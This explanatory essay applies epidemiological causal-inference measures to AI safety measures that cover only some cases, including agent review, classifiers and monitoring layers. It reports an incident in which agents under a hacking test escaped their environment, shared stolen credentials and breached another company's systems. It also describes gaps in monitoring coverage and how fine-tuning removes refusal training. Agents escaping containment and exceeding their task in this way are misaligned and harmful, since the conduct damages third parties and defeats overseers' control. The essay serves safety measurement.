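# How to measure the effect of AI safety measures that cannot be applied to every case

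## Safety measures with limited reach and the effects they can have

An AI safety measure is anything a developer does to make harm from an AI system less likely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable) over what users type, and have a person or a second model check what an agent is about to do. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and calling other software. Few of these measures reach every case. A classifier on the developer's servers does not cover downloaded copies of the model, and a human reviewer reads far more slowly than an agent acts, so the reviewer cannot check every action.

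A safety measure may prevent nearly all the harm in the cases where it is applied and still leave most of the total harm, because most of it occurs in other cases. *Coverage* is the share of cases to which a developer currently applies the measure, and *reach* is the set of cases to which the developer could apply it. A case can be a request, a tool call (one use of outside software by an agent), a whole task or a user, as long as the definition stays the same throughout.

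Epidemiologists have long dealt with treatments that only some patients can take. Most of the vocabulary here comes from epidemiology and from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under different actions. A preliminary literature search found no work that applies the full set of epidemiological effect measures to AI safety. The definitions carry over fairly easily, but the assumptions behind them sometimes clearly don't hold for AI systems.

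### Potential outcomes

The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) begins with a patient called Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If we somehow knew that he would have lived without the transplant, we could say that it caused his death. Another patient, Hera, also receives a transplant and lives, but she would have lived without it, so it had no effect on her survival. In both cases, the effect is a comparison between the same person's two potential outcomes, which are the outcome with the treatment and the outcome without it.

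The same notation works for an agent's task. Let Y(1) be the outcome if someone reviews the agent's proposed actions and Y(0) the outcome if nobody does, where 1 is harm and 0 is no harm. The harm prevented by review is Y(0) − Y(1), which is positive when review helps and negative when it does damage. If the agent is about to delete a customer's database and a reviewer would stop it, then Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, so review prevents one harm. If the task is harmless either way, or if the reviewer would miss the problem, the two outcomes are equal and review has no effect. Review can do damage when, for instance, a reviewer blocks an agent halfway through a change and leaves a system broken.

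Only one of the two outcomes can be observed for any task, but claims about the other are common. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, claimed that the company's current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This monitoring uses automated systems to examine an agent's written reasoning, along with its actions, for signs of misbehaviour. The claim is about Y(1), the outcome with the current monitoring, but only Y(0), the outcome without it, took place.

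OpenAI later tested an upgraded monitor on a simulation of the incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the alert could have come about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is decent evidence about detection but weaker evidence about harm, which also depends on how people would have responded to the alert. OpenAI believes, but has not shown, that they would have had time to step in.

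Researchers cannot observe individual effects, so they estimate average effects instead. Hernán and Robins note that defining an average effect requires an outcome, a pair of actions to compare and a well-defined population. The question "How well does it work?" leaves all three unspecified.

Even the action can be hard to define. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2020) uses a trial in 31 Belarusian maternity hospitals that offered some mothers a programme to encourage breastfeeding and gave the others standard care. When we ask whether the intervention raised babies' weight at three months, the "treatment" could be the offer of the programme, taking part in it, starting to breastfeed, or continuing for the full three months. Each version has its own effect, and the right one to measure depends on who will use the answer.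 A health authority controls only the offer, and the mother decides the rest.

Agent review has the same layers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks certain tool calls before they run. OpenAI can recommend the mode, a customer can switch it on, and the second model can examine a particular call. A study of the recommendation could find a small effect and a study of the examined calls a large one, and both could be correct. Researchers can avoid confusing these effects by defining the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, before analysing the data. Goetghebeur and colleagues complain that researchers tend to choose a method of analysis first and leave the causal question vague.

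### Why measures leave cases out

The hardest limit is technical. The usual classifiers and monitors need every request to pass through the developer's servers. When a developer releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), anyone can run it on their own machines, and the developer never sees the requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, notes in general terms that providers of open weights may follow different practices from those that offer a model as an online service. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but the Forum reports that further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo it. Refusal training therefore covers a downloaded copy only as long as the new owner leaves it in place.

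Expense sets a softer limit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use, with wide variation between workloads. A company can afford that, but it has an obvious reason not to monitor everything. Human attention is scarcer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code from a superior programmer. Checking every trivial step would also slow an agent down, which is presumably why auto-review in Codex applies only to tool calls that need elevated permissions.

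Developers also save money by running expensive checks only on material that cheaper checks flag, so coverage differs between checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (August 2026) describes a system with four automated layers, followed by human response. Detectors that inspect a model's internal activity run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, and they pass suspicious material to more expensive automated investigators. A developer could truthfully claim that monitoring covers every run when only the first layer does, so developers have to specify which layer a coverage figure describes.

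Contracts and privacy promises can also prevent developers from applying a safety measure to some cases. For example, a developer that has agreed not to keep a business customer's data cannot review that data later. This example is hypothetical, and a search found no documented one.

Sometimes the developer deliberately leaves cases out by giving different users or models different safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum counts tiered access and staged deployment among common practices. Safeguards can also differ between customers and the developer's own staff. OpenAI acknowledged that its research workloads often lack the safeguards it uses in its products. It ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found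 that the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that Codex customers get. The company built this test itself after the incident, but such a large difference suggests that the tier mattered a good deal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still sets different measures for the two settings, pairing research with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring.

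Finally, a measure may have limited reach because the developer has not finished rolling it out. Before the incident, OpenAI aimed its monitoring mainly at internal deployments and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. According to the August technical report, OpenAI was still "ramping up" chain-of-thought monitoring, with the aim of covering every workload that connects a model to tools. By the end of October, The Tribune reported, the system covered every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, plus all internal Codex traffic. It also covered "most" workloads for models above the level of the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, and selected external deployments. The benefit of covering the remaining workloads depends heavily on whether "most" means,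 say, 55% or 99%.

A statement about which cases a safety measure could apply to should specify a date and a budget, because some limits on its reach can change. Engineers can close a rollout gap in months, a limit set by tier lasts until someone changes the policy, and a limit set by cost depends on the money available. However, a check that runs on the developer's servers will never reach a downloaded copy of the model.

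### A worked example

Suppose a developer's agent carries out 10,000 tasks, and on 3,000 of them a reviewer checks the agent's proposed actions before they take effect. The tasks fall into three groups. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and don't show how well real review works.

| Group | Tasks | Reviewed now | Harm without review | Harm with review | Harmed tasks at present |
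|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| B: risky, review possible | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 2% | 100 + 20 = 120 |
| C: risky, review impossible | 2,000 | 0 | 10% | 2%, if review were somehow possible | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,000 | | | 370 |

The last column lists the unreviewed tasks first. In Group A, harm occurs in 1% of the 4,000 unreviewed tasks, or 40, and in 0.5% of the 2,000 reviewed tasks, or 10. Group C could be tasks that run inside a customer's closed network, where the developer cannot see the actions beforehand but hears about any harm later.

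The measure covers 30% of all tasks, or 37.5% of the 8,000 within its reach. Group C contains a fifth of the tasks and accounts for 54% of the harm.

A developer with good records might be able to estimate the harm rates in the table for reviewed and unreviewed tasks in Groups A and B, and for unreviewed tasks in Group C. The 2% rate for reviewed tasks in Group C is an assumption, because no such tasks exist. In a real deployment, someone would have to argue for that figure, perhaps by claiming that Group C tasks are similar to Group B tasks.

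Review halves harm in Group A and cuts it by four-fifths in Group B. For all 10,000 tasks together, one could compare always reviewing with never reviewing, or compare present practice with either full coverage or coverage of the 8,000 tasks that reviewers can reach. These comparisons are all valid, but they give different numbers from the same table, and one cannot stand in for another. For example, the gain from reviewing every task would be the wrong figure to cite as a reason to hire reviewers who can never see Group C.

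### From records to potential outcomes

The table gives the average potential outcomes for each group, but a real developer has only records of which tasks got a review and which ended in harm. Four conditions connect these records to the averages in the table.

*Consistency* holds when the observed outcome for a case equals its potential outcome under the treatment it received. This becomes doubtful when one label covers several treatments. Codex auto-review, for example, may block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it, and a user who confirms everything gets much less protection. Goetghebeur and colleagues point out that an estimate then averages over the mix of versions in the data. A developer who changes the mix should expect a different effect.

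*Exchangeability* holds when treated and untreated cases with the same recorded features would, on average, have had the same outcomes under the same treatment. Across the whole table, harm occurs in 1% of reviewed tasks and about 4.9% of unreviewed ones, but part of that gap arises because a third of the reviewed tasks are risky, compared with three-sevenths of the unreviewed ones. Comparing tasks within Group A and within Group B removes this problem in the example. But if reviewers picked the tasks that looked worst to them, for reasons nobody recorded, even the comparison within groups would make review look less useful than it is.

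*Positivity* holds when every kind of case has some chance of receiving each treatment that the estimand compares. The chance of review is one in three in Group A, one in two in Group B and zero in Group C, so any comparison that involves reviewing Group C violates positivity.

*Interference* occurs when treating one case changes the outcome of another, and the usual methods assume that this does not happen. In an example from Hernán and Robins, Hera's transplant upsets Zeus so much that he does not survive his own. Zeus's outcome with a transplant then has no single value, because it depends on whether Hera has one too. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared techniques and stolen credentials on an improvised message board, so stopping one early could have changed what the others could do.

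### Cases missed by chance and cases out of reach

Positivity can fail because a certain kind of case happened not to get the measure, or because it never could. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) calls these stochastic and deterministic violations, while other authors call them practical and structural. More data can fix a stochastic violation, but even an infinite sample would not fix a deterministic one, as *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) stresses.

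When everyone of a certain kind in a sample took an action, it takes knowledge from outside the data to tell whether such people could have avoided it. Zivich and colleagues show this with a made-up sample of 246 people, in which all fifteen people with a particular combination of characteristics took the action under study. People like them may be unable to avoid it, or each may have had a 1% chance of avoiding it and the sample was, in the paper's word, "unlucky". That would not take much bad luck, because fifteen independent people with a 1% chance each would all take the action 86% of the time.

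AI developers have far larger samples, but even a long log with no reviews cannot show whether review is rare or impossible. Suppose a log contains 2,000 tasks of one kind, none of them reviewed. If each task had a 1% chance of review, this would be almost impossible. If the chance were 0.1%, it would happen about 13% of the time. The log therefore rules out frequent review but not rare review. To establish that review is impossible, someone has to know whether the reviewing software has any connection to the place where those tasks run.

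It can also be unclear whether a violation is structural. Zivich and colleagues mention patients with a penicillin allergy, who are occasionally given penicillin by mistake. They are still willing to call this violation structural, because doctors never intend to give these patients the drug. A few accidental reviews of tasks that a contract puts off limits would be similar. They would give an analyst some data, though perhaps not on anything resembling a policy that someone could adopt.

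Jensen, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and responses to positivity violations in longitudinal studies*, propose using an "inability to intervene" variable to record when a treatment is not possible. They added this variable to the usual data on intensive-care patients on mechanical ventilators to study how controlling blood oxygen levels over time affects the risk of death. They found that such a variable will often be a time-dependent confounder, meaning a factor that changes over time and influences both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a patient whose lungs are failing may be impossible to bring to the target oxygen level, and is also more likely to die.

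For agent review, the variable would be an extra yes-or-no field in the log, recording whether a reviewer could have checked the task at that moment. Ideally a second field would give the reason, since a gap in the rollout requires a different plan from a closed network. Whether a task can be reviewed may well be correlated with its risk. For example, the research workloads that OpenAI ran without its production safeguards included the tests of hacking ability, which are not a random sample of what its models do.

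Without the field, an analyst of the worked example might merge Groups B and C, which have the same harm rate without review, into 4,000 risky tasks, of which 1,000 got a review. Positivity would seem to hold, because every risky task would appear to have a one-in-four chance of review. The analyst would then apply Group B's 2% rate to tasks that no reviewer can see. That guess is right in the table because the example gives Group C the same rates as Group B. With real tasks, nobody could check the guess or, without the field, know that it needed checking.

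## Comparing always with never applying the measure

To measure how well agent review works, a developer could compare two imaginary versions of the same 10,000 tasks, one where a reviewer checks every task and one where nobody checks any. The difference in harm is the *average exposure effect*, written E[Y(0)] − E[Y(1)], where E is the average over all the tasks. Most textbooks call it the average treatment effect and subtract in the opposite order.

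Without any review, harm would occur in 1% of the 6,000 routine tasks and 10% of the 4,000 risky ones, or 60 + 400 = 460 tasks. If every task were reviewed, the rates would be 0.5% and 2%, or 30 + 80 = 110 tasks. Reviewing every task instead of none would therefore prevent 350 harms per 10,000 tasks, lowering the harm rate by 3.5 percentage points. This calculation does not use the 370 harms that occur at present or the number of tasks that reviewers now check.

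### Covered and uncovered cases

Analysts can also make the comparison for only some of the tasks. *Causal Effects*, a University of Oxford chapter on causal inference, defines the average effect of treatment on the treated, which is the average among only the cases that received the treatment, and a matching average for the cases that did not. For agent review, these are the average effects among covered and uncovered tasks.

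| Tasks | Number | Harmed if never reviewed | Harmed if always reviewed | Harms prevented | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered now | 3,000 | 120 | 30 | 90 | 3.0 points |
| Not covered now | 7,000 | 340 | 80 | 260 | 3.7 points |
| All | 10,000 | 460 | 110 | 350 | 3.5 points |

The overall effect is the average of the other two, weighted by the share of tasks in each row: 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 3.71 = 3.5. Review helps slightly less on average in the covered tasks because fewer of them are risky.

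If the developer moved its reviewers so that the same 3,000 reviews covered all of Group B and 1,000 tasks in Group A, the effect would rise to 5.5 points among covered tasks and fall to 2.6 points among the rest. The overall effect would still be 3.5 points, because it compares reviewing every task with reviewing none, and neither scenario depends on which tasks get reviewed today.

None of these effects equals the raw gap of 3.9 points between unreviewed and reviewed tasks in the developer's records, because the unreviewed tasks were riskier to begin with.

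The Oxford chapter uses car safety to show that the overall effect can be the wrong one for a decision. A government considering whether to make a new safety measure compulsory needs the effect on people who choose not to use it, rather than on all car users, because the law would change nothing for those who already use it. Similarly, a developer that wants to extend review needs the effect on the uncovered tasks, though the 3.7 points in the table include Group C, where review cannot be extended. A developer deciding whether to keep its current reviewers needs the number of harms they prevent now, which is 90.

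### Tests with the safeguard on and off

A developer cannot repeat a real deployment, but testers can give a model the same tasks with the safeguard on and with it off, then subtract one rate of harm from the other. They can reset the software and start the same task again, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a new heart and withhold it. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, testers need several runs of each task.

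This comparison measures the average exposure effect for the tasks in the test. Test designers tend to favour dangerous tasks because they learn little from harmless ones. Suppose a test contains 900 risky tasks and 100 routine ones, with the harm rates of the worked example. On average, 91 tasks would end in harm without review and 18.5 with it. The effect is 7.25 percentage points, more than twice the figure for the deployment, although the reviewers are equally good in both.

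The percentage reduction changes less, from 76% in the deployment to 80% in the test, because risky tasks account for most of the harm in both. In a test made up of routine tasks, the reduction would be 50%.

If testers report the groups separately, someone who knows the makeup of the deployment can reweight them. Review prevents harm in 0.5% of routine tasks and 8% of risky ones, so a deployment with 60% routine tasks and 40% risky ones again gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.5 points. This assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones in their group, which is a strong assumption when the tasks were written for a test. *Generalizing Study Results*, by Lesko, Buchanan and colleagues, makes the target population part of the causal question, alongside the outcome and the treatments. If a safety test doesn't specify a target population, readers have to supply one, and most will probably think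 of the deployment.

Models and safeguards also change. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials of how AI affects what people can do, advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. The same caution makes sense for safeguards. If a classifier worked well on one version of a model, its developer has some reason to expect good results on the next version but still has to check.

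### Pre- and post-mitigation evaluation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish both halves of this comparison. A *pre-mitigation* evaluation tests a model that has no safety measures and refuses nothing. It indicates what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the safeguards. A *post-mitigation* evaluation tests the model with its refusal training and filters in place, which is closer to what an ordinary user uses.

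The results with and without the measure matter as well as the difference between them. If a model complies with 90% of dangerous requests without safeguards and 50% with them, the safeguards have an effect of 40 points. They have the same effect on a model that goes from 45% to 5%, but the two models should be treated differently. Bowen and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it will do. They think a model with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may be fit for an online service, where the developer keeps the weights, but not for open release. A model without dangerous abilities may be safe to release even if it rarely refuses, though its developer should fix this before building a more capable one.

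Anyone who wants to know what the safeguards achieve needs both numbers, because an effect is a comparison between them. A developer deciding whether to deploy may often need only one, since deployment might be justified if the model cannot do anything dangerous or if it reliably refuses to. But Bowen and colleagues argue that evaluations should also guide later decisions, such as how heavily to guard the model's weights, and this seems right.

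The case study by Bowen and colleagues is not a true on-and-off comparison, because companies keep their pre-mitigation models private. They instead estimated each model's abilities from WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are mild enough for models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

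OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, against 55% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. On abilities alone, o1 and GPT-4o look the same, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, while the other three models complied with 10–15%, or about four to six requests each. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary by Bowen and colleagues, sets thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and only GPT-4o is above both. The summary calls these thresholds arbitrary, and if the accuracy threshold is raised to 80%, all four models might be suitable for deployment.

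An appendix to the original paper compares the same requests with and without refusal training. Bowen and colleagues took five of Meta's Llama 3 models, whose weights anyone can download, and trained copies on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model, refused 80% of the 39 chemistry requests before this retraining and 8% after it. If any answer counts as harm, refusal training prevents harm in 72% of these requests. Across the five models, the effect ranges from 38 to 81 percentage points.

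Counting any answer as harmful is a broad definition, though, since a wrong answer may be useless to a would-be poisoner. Bowen and colleagues also scored whether the answers were correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 18% with its refusal training and 15% without it, so the 72-point effect shrinks to 3 points in the opposite direction. They rightly give these scores little weight, since one of the smaller models supposedly answered 18% of the requests correctly while refusing 84% of them, which adds up to more than 100%. Even so, a developer that reports a large effect on refusals has not yet shown that the training greatly reduces harm.

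"Off" can be as hard to define as "harm". Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so a version without safeguards may never have existed, and someone has to make one for the test. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. If the safeguards still partly work in the "off" version, the measured effect is too small. The measured effect can also be too large, because testers never find every *jailbreak* (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) and real attackers may find more.

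Bowen and colleagues surveyed practice in early 2025 and found that companies rarely evaluated their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic reported only on "low-refusal" versions of its models, without defining the term, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the survey is a poor guide to what companies publish now.

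OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face incident in 2026 are a more recent comparison of the same kind. The setting that Codex customers get could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of the baseline, but we can't calculate the average exposure effect from that ratio without knowing the baseline. The setting would prevent an attack in nearly 40% of runs if the baseline rate were 40%, but in only about one run in a thousand if it were 0.1%. The two settings also differ in more than one way, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the reduction.

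### Why compare always with never?

The main advantage of the average exposure effect is that it describes the safety measure regardless of how much a company uses it. Suppose two developers have identical tasks and equally good reviewers. One reviews the 3,000 tasks of the worked example and prevents 90 harms, and the other reviews all 8,000 tasks within reach and prevents 190. The average exposure effect is 350 harms for both, but someone who compared only the totals prevented might conclude that the second developer had better reviewers.

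The effect still depends on the mix of tasks. If the number of routine tasks doubled, the effect would drop from 3.5 points to 2.4 even if the quality of review stayed the same, so a developer claims too much if it quotes the effect as a fixed property of its reviewers.

The comparison also lets us rank different measures by strength, regardless of how often each is currently used. An automated monitor that halved the harm in every group would prevent 230 harms if it were always used instead of never. Review would prevent more on the same comparison, so it is the stronger safeguard, even if the monitor currently runs on many more tasks and prevents more harm in total.

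Finally, comparing always with never applying the measure is close to the choice that an individual faces. *From Exposures to Population Interventions* (Westreich, 2014) suggests that such comparisons are perhaps most valuable for clinical care and lifestyle decisions. A customer about to start a task can have it reviewed or not, and the developer's coverage of other tasks doesn't matter to her. The overall average reduction in risk, 3.5 points, is the right figure for her only if she has no idea which group her task belongs to. Review lowers the risk by 8 points for a task in Group B and by half a point for one in Group A. Statisticians call an effect for cases with particular features a *conditional average treatment effect*.

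### When "always" is impossible

In the example, the developer's reviewers cannot see the tasks in group C, which account for 160 (46%) of the 350 harms that reviewing every task would prevent. Adding reviewers would therefore prevent far fewer than 350 harms.

The average exposure effect can also mislead when comparing measures. Suppose the automated monitor can run inside the customers' closed networks, where human reviewers cannot go. Applied everywhere they can be, the monitor prevents 230 harms and review prevents 190. The monitor is then the better choice for a developer that can afford only one of them. The average exposure effect still puts review well ahead, because it includes harm that review would prevent only if reviewers could work in places they cannot reach.

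The overall effect of 350 also depends on the assumed 2% harm rate for reviewed tasks in Group C. If review only halved the harm in that group, the overall effect would be 290, and if review did nothing there, it would be 190. Analysts can set bounds on the effect without knowing the true rate, but they cannot get a single number from the records alone.

Even in Groups A and B, reviewing every task may work less well than the reviewing the developer has observed. Its reviewers now check 3,000 tasks, and full coverage would give them more than three times as many. Suppose the extra load made them careless and harm occurred in 5% of reviewed risky tasks instead of 2%. Always reviewing would then leave 230 harmed tasks, and the effect would fall to 230 harmed tasks prevented. The developer could avoid this by hiring enough good reviewers, if it could find them.

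These objections apply to some treatments more than others. One of the effects that Goetghebeur and colleagues define for the Belarusian breastfeeding trial compares offering the programme to every mother with offering it to none. A health authority could do either, but it could not make every mother attend. Similarly, OpenAI could recommend auto-review to all its Codex customers, but it could not make them all switch it on without taking away the choice.

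Including unreachable cases can still help the developer plan research and negotiations. The 160 harms in Group C show what it might gain by persuading those customers to admit a reviewer, or by building a review tool that runs on their side. But it would be misleading to present the whole 350 as achievable with the developer's present tools, so the developer should state how much of the effect is out of reach.

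### Other meanings of the name

Epidemiologists use "exposure" for anything that might affect health, including a treatment. In *From Patients to Policy*, Westreich (2017) distinguishes "exposure effects", which matter more to patients and individuals, from effects that matter more to public health. Other authors use similar terms for different quantities, so readers should check the formula before comparing results.

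Some of the confusion comes from work on interference, where one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. An exposure effect there may concern a single pattern of treatment among connected people. *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) warns that such an effect can be large and positive even when treating everyone would do no good, because other effects cancel it out. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) calls the comparison between treating everyone and treating no one the average global-intervention effect. Older names for it include "global average treatment effect" and "all-or-nothing effect".

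The most confusing case is *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (Forastiere, Li and Baccini, 2024), which uses exactly the same name, "average exposure effect", for the average outcome under people's actual exposure minus the average under some hypothetical change. The paper's example is a policy that keeps the reproduction number of COVID-19 (the number of people each infected person goes on to infect) below 1 for a month. Applied to agent review, the formula would start from the 370 harms that occur now, instead of the 460 that would occur if nobody reviewed anything.

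## Measuring how much present harm the missing coverage accounts for

A developer that reviews only some of its agent's tasks may want to know how much of the remaining harm comes from the gaps in review. To estimate this, it compares the harm that occurs now with the harm that would occur if it reviewed every task. The difference is the *attributable effect*, written E[Y] − E[Y(1)], where Y is the outcome under present practice. In the worked example, 370 of every 10,000 tasks now end in harm and 110 would under full coverage, so the attributable effect is 260 harms per 10,000 tasks, or 2.6 percentage points. Dividing it by present harm gives the *attributable fraction*, 260/370, or 70%.

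Epidemiologists usually calculate this fraction for a harmful exposure, such as smoking, as the share of the disease that would disappear without it. Review is protective, so the harmful exposure here is the absence of review. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, use the name "preventable fraction" when the treatment is protective, but they point out that swapping the labels "exposed" and "unexposed" makes the two fractions the same. Both are *population intervention effects*, which compare present practice with some change in who gets the treatment.

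### Harm already prevented

The 260 harms don't include the 460 − 370 = 90 that the current reviewers already prevent.

| Group | Harmed if never reviewed | Harmed now | Harmed if always reviewed | Already prevented | Attributable to missing coverage | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 40% |
| B | 200 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 67% |
| C | 200 | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 | 80% |
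| All | 460 | 370 | 110 | 90 | 260 | 70% |

The 90 and the 260 add up to 350, the average exposure effect. The two quantities always add up to this effect because present harm, E[Y], cancels out: (E[Y(0)] − E[Y]) + (E[Y] − E[Y(1)]) = E[Y(0)] − E[Y(1)].

Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) drew the same distinction for COVID-19 vaccines in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*. They call a death "averted" if the actual vaccination campaign prevented it, and "avertible" if vaccination could have prevented it but didn't because people went unvaccinated. In these terms, the developer's reviewers avert 90 harms and another 260 are avertible.

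As a developer extends review, harms move from the second total to the first while the sum stays at 350. A small attributable effect may mean coverage is nearly complete, but it may also mean review does very little. If the reviewers never caught anything, the attributable effect would be zero at any level of coverage. Also reporting the harm already prevented distinguishes the two cases.

The fraction can also stay the same while the amount of harm changes a lot. If better training halved every harm rate in the example, the missing coverage would account for 130 harms instead of 260, but the fraction would still be 70%.

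Gonçalves and Suzuki show that the overall fraction is an average of the group fractions, weighted by each group's share of the *harmed* cases. Group A contains 60% of the tasks but gets 14% of the weight, while Group C gets 54%. Someone who read only the overall 70% would overestimate what more review could do for routine tasks, where the fraction is 40%. Gonçalves and Suzuki recommend considering separate figures for each group, which seems especially sensible here because reviewers can't reach the group with the largest fraction.

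### Harm without review and harm from the lack of it

Of the 370 harmed tasks, 340 had no review, but 80 of those would have ended in harm even with a reviewer. Missing coverage therefore accounts for the other 260, or about 70% of the harmed tasks.

Steen, Morzywołek and colleagues (2022), in *Handling time-dependent exposures and confounders when estimating attributable fractions*, distinguish patients who die *with* an infection from those who die *from* one. They studied 1,478 patients on mechanical ventilation in intensive care at Ghent University Hospital, 14.5% of whom died there within 30 days. About 36% of those who died had caught a bacterial infection in the unit. A simple comparison with uninfected patients put the attributable fraction, the share of deaths attributable to infection, at 13.1%. Accounting for when each infection began lowered the estimate to 9.0%. Also adjusting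 for the patients' characteristics and how ill they were shortly before infection lowered it to 1.4%, about a ninth of the first estimate. They present the analysis as an illustration of methods and warn against treating it as conclusive evidence about infections.

A developer with complete incident records can count the harm from both the 3,000 reviewed tasks and the 7,000 unreviewed ones. It has to estimate only how much harm the 7,000 would have caused if someone had reviewed them. The crudest method is to assume the same 1% harm rate as the reviewed tasks, which gives an attributable fraction of 73% instead of the true 70%. The error would grow if the reviewers had mostly reviewed safe tasks. The assumption about how much review reduces harm in Group C matters more. If review only halved the harm there, the missing coverage would account for 200 harms, or 54% of the total.

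The attributable effect is also a net figure. *Using Case Description Information to Reduce Sensitivity to Bias* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many breast cancers are due to alcohol, assuming that heavier drinking never prevents a case. The equivalent assumption for agents, that review never causes harm, is doubtful. Suppose full coverage would prevent 280 of the present harms and cause 20 new ones. The attributable effect would be 260, but 76% of the tasks that now end in harm would turn out well, rather than the 70% expected if review never caused harm. Gonçalves and Suzuki call the 76% the preventable proportion. Records show only one outcome per task, so they can't distinguish this case from one in which review prevents 260 harms and causes none.

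### Adding fractions and explaining single incidents

Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. If a cancer needed both smoking and alcohol to develop, removing either one would have prevented it, so it counts towards both fractions. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, cite published estimates for deaths from oesophageal cancer: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These five causes alone total 115.8%.

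The same thing happens when safety measures overlap. Suppose a tighter sandbox would have prevented 200 of the 370 harms, or 54%. Adding the 70% for review gives 124%, because at least 90 of the harms could have been prevented by either measure alone. A developer that relied on this sum would overestimate how much harm the two measures would prevent together.

Lee and Wu propose dividing the total into shares that add up to exactly 100%, with separate shares for combinations of causes. For oral cancer deaths among men in Taiwan, they attribute 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone and 27.1% to chewing and smoking together. A programme that ended the chewing would prevent both shares, or 45.6% of the deaths. For a developer choosing its next safeguard, a total like this is the useful one, even though other safeguards could also prevent some of the same harms.

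A broad definition of the exposure can also inflate the fraction. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) notes that one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old. Similarly, nearly all harm from agents is attributable to letting them use tools, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide which tool calls to check.

The fraction also doesn't show which incidents review would have prevented, only that 260 of the 340 tasks that led to harm without review would have gone well with it. It would be a mistake to tell the customer in one of these incidents that there is a 76% chance (260/340) that the lack of review was to blame. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat an attributable fraction as the probability that an exposure contributed to one person's illness.

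An exposure can contribute to an incident without changing the final count. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes an *etiologic* case, in which the exposure helped to cause the disease, from an *excess* case, in which the disease would not have occurred during the study without it. Suppose an unreviewed agent deletes a database on Monday. A reviewer would have stopped it, but a faulty script would then have deleted the same database on Wednesday. The lack of review helped to cause Monday's loss, but review would not have changed the number of databases lost that week. The attributable fraction counts only excess cases, so missing review may have contributed to more incidents than the fraction indicates.

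### How the coverage would be achieved

In *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, Greenland (2005) criticises health researchers for estimating what would happen if a cause of death vanished without saying what would make it vanish. He describes a lifelong heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If someone had persuaded the man never to start smoking, he might have lived much longer, because his risk of heart disease would also have been lower. If an unusually good chemotherapy had cured the cancer, he might have died of a heart attack soon afterwards. Lung cancer is removed as the cause of death in both cases, so the number of years he would have gained depends on how it is removed.

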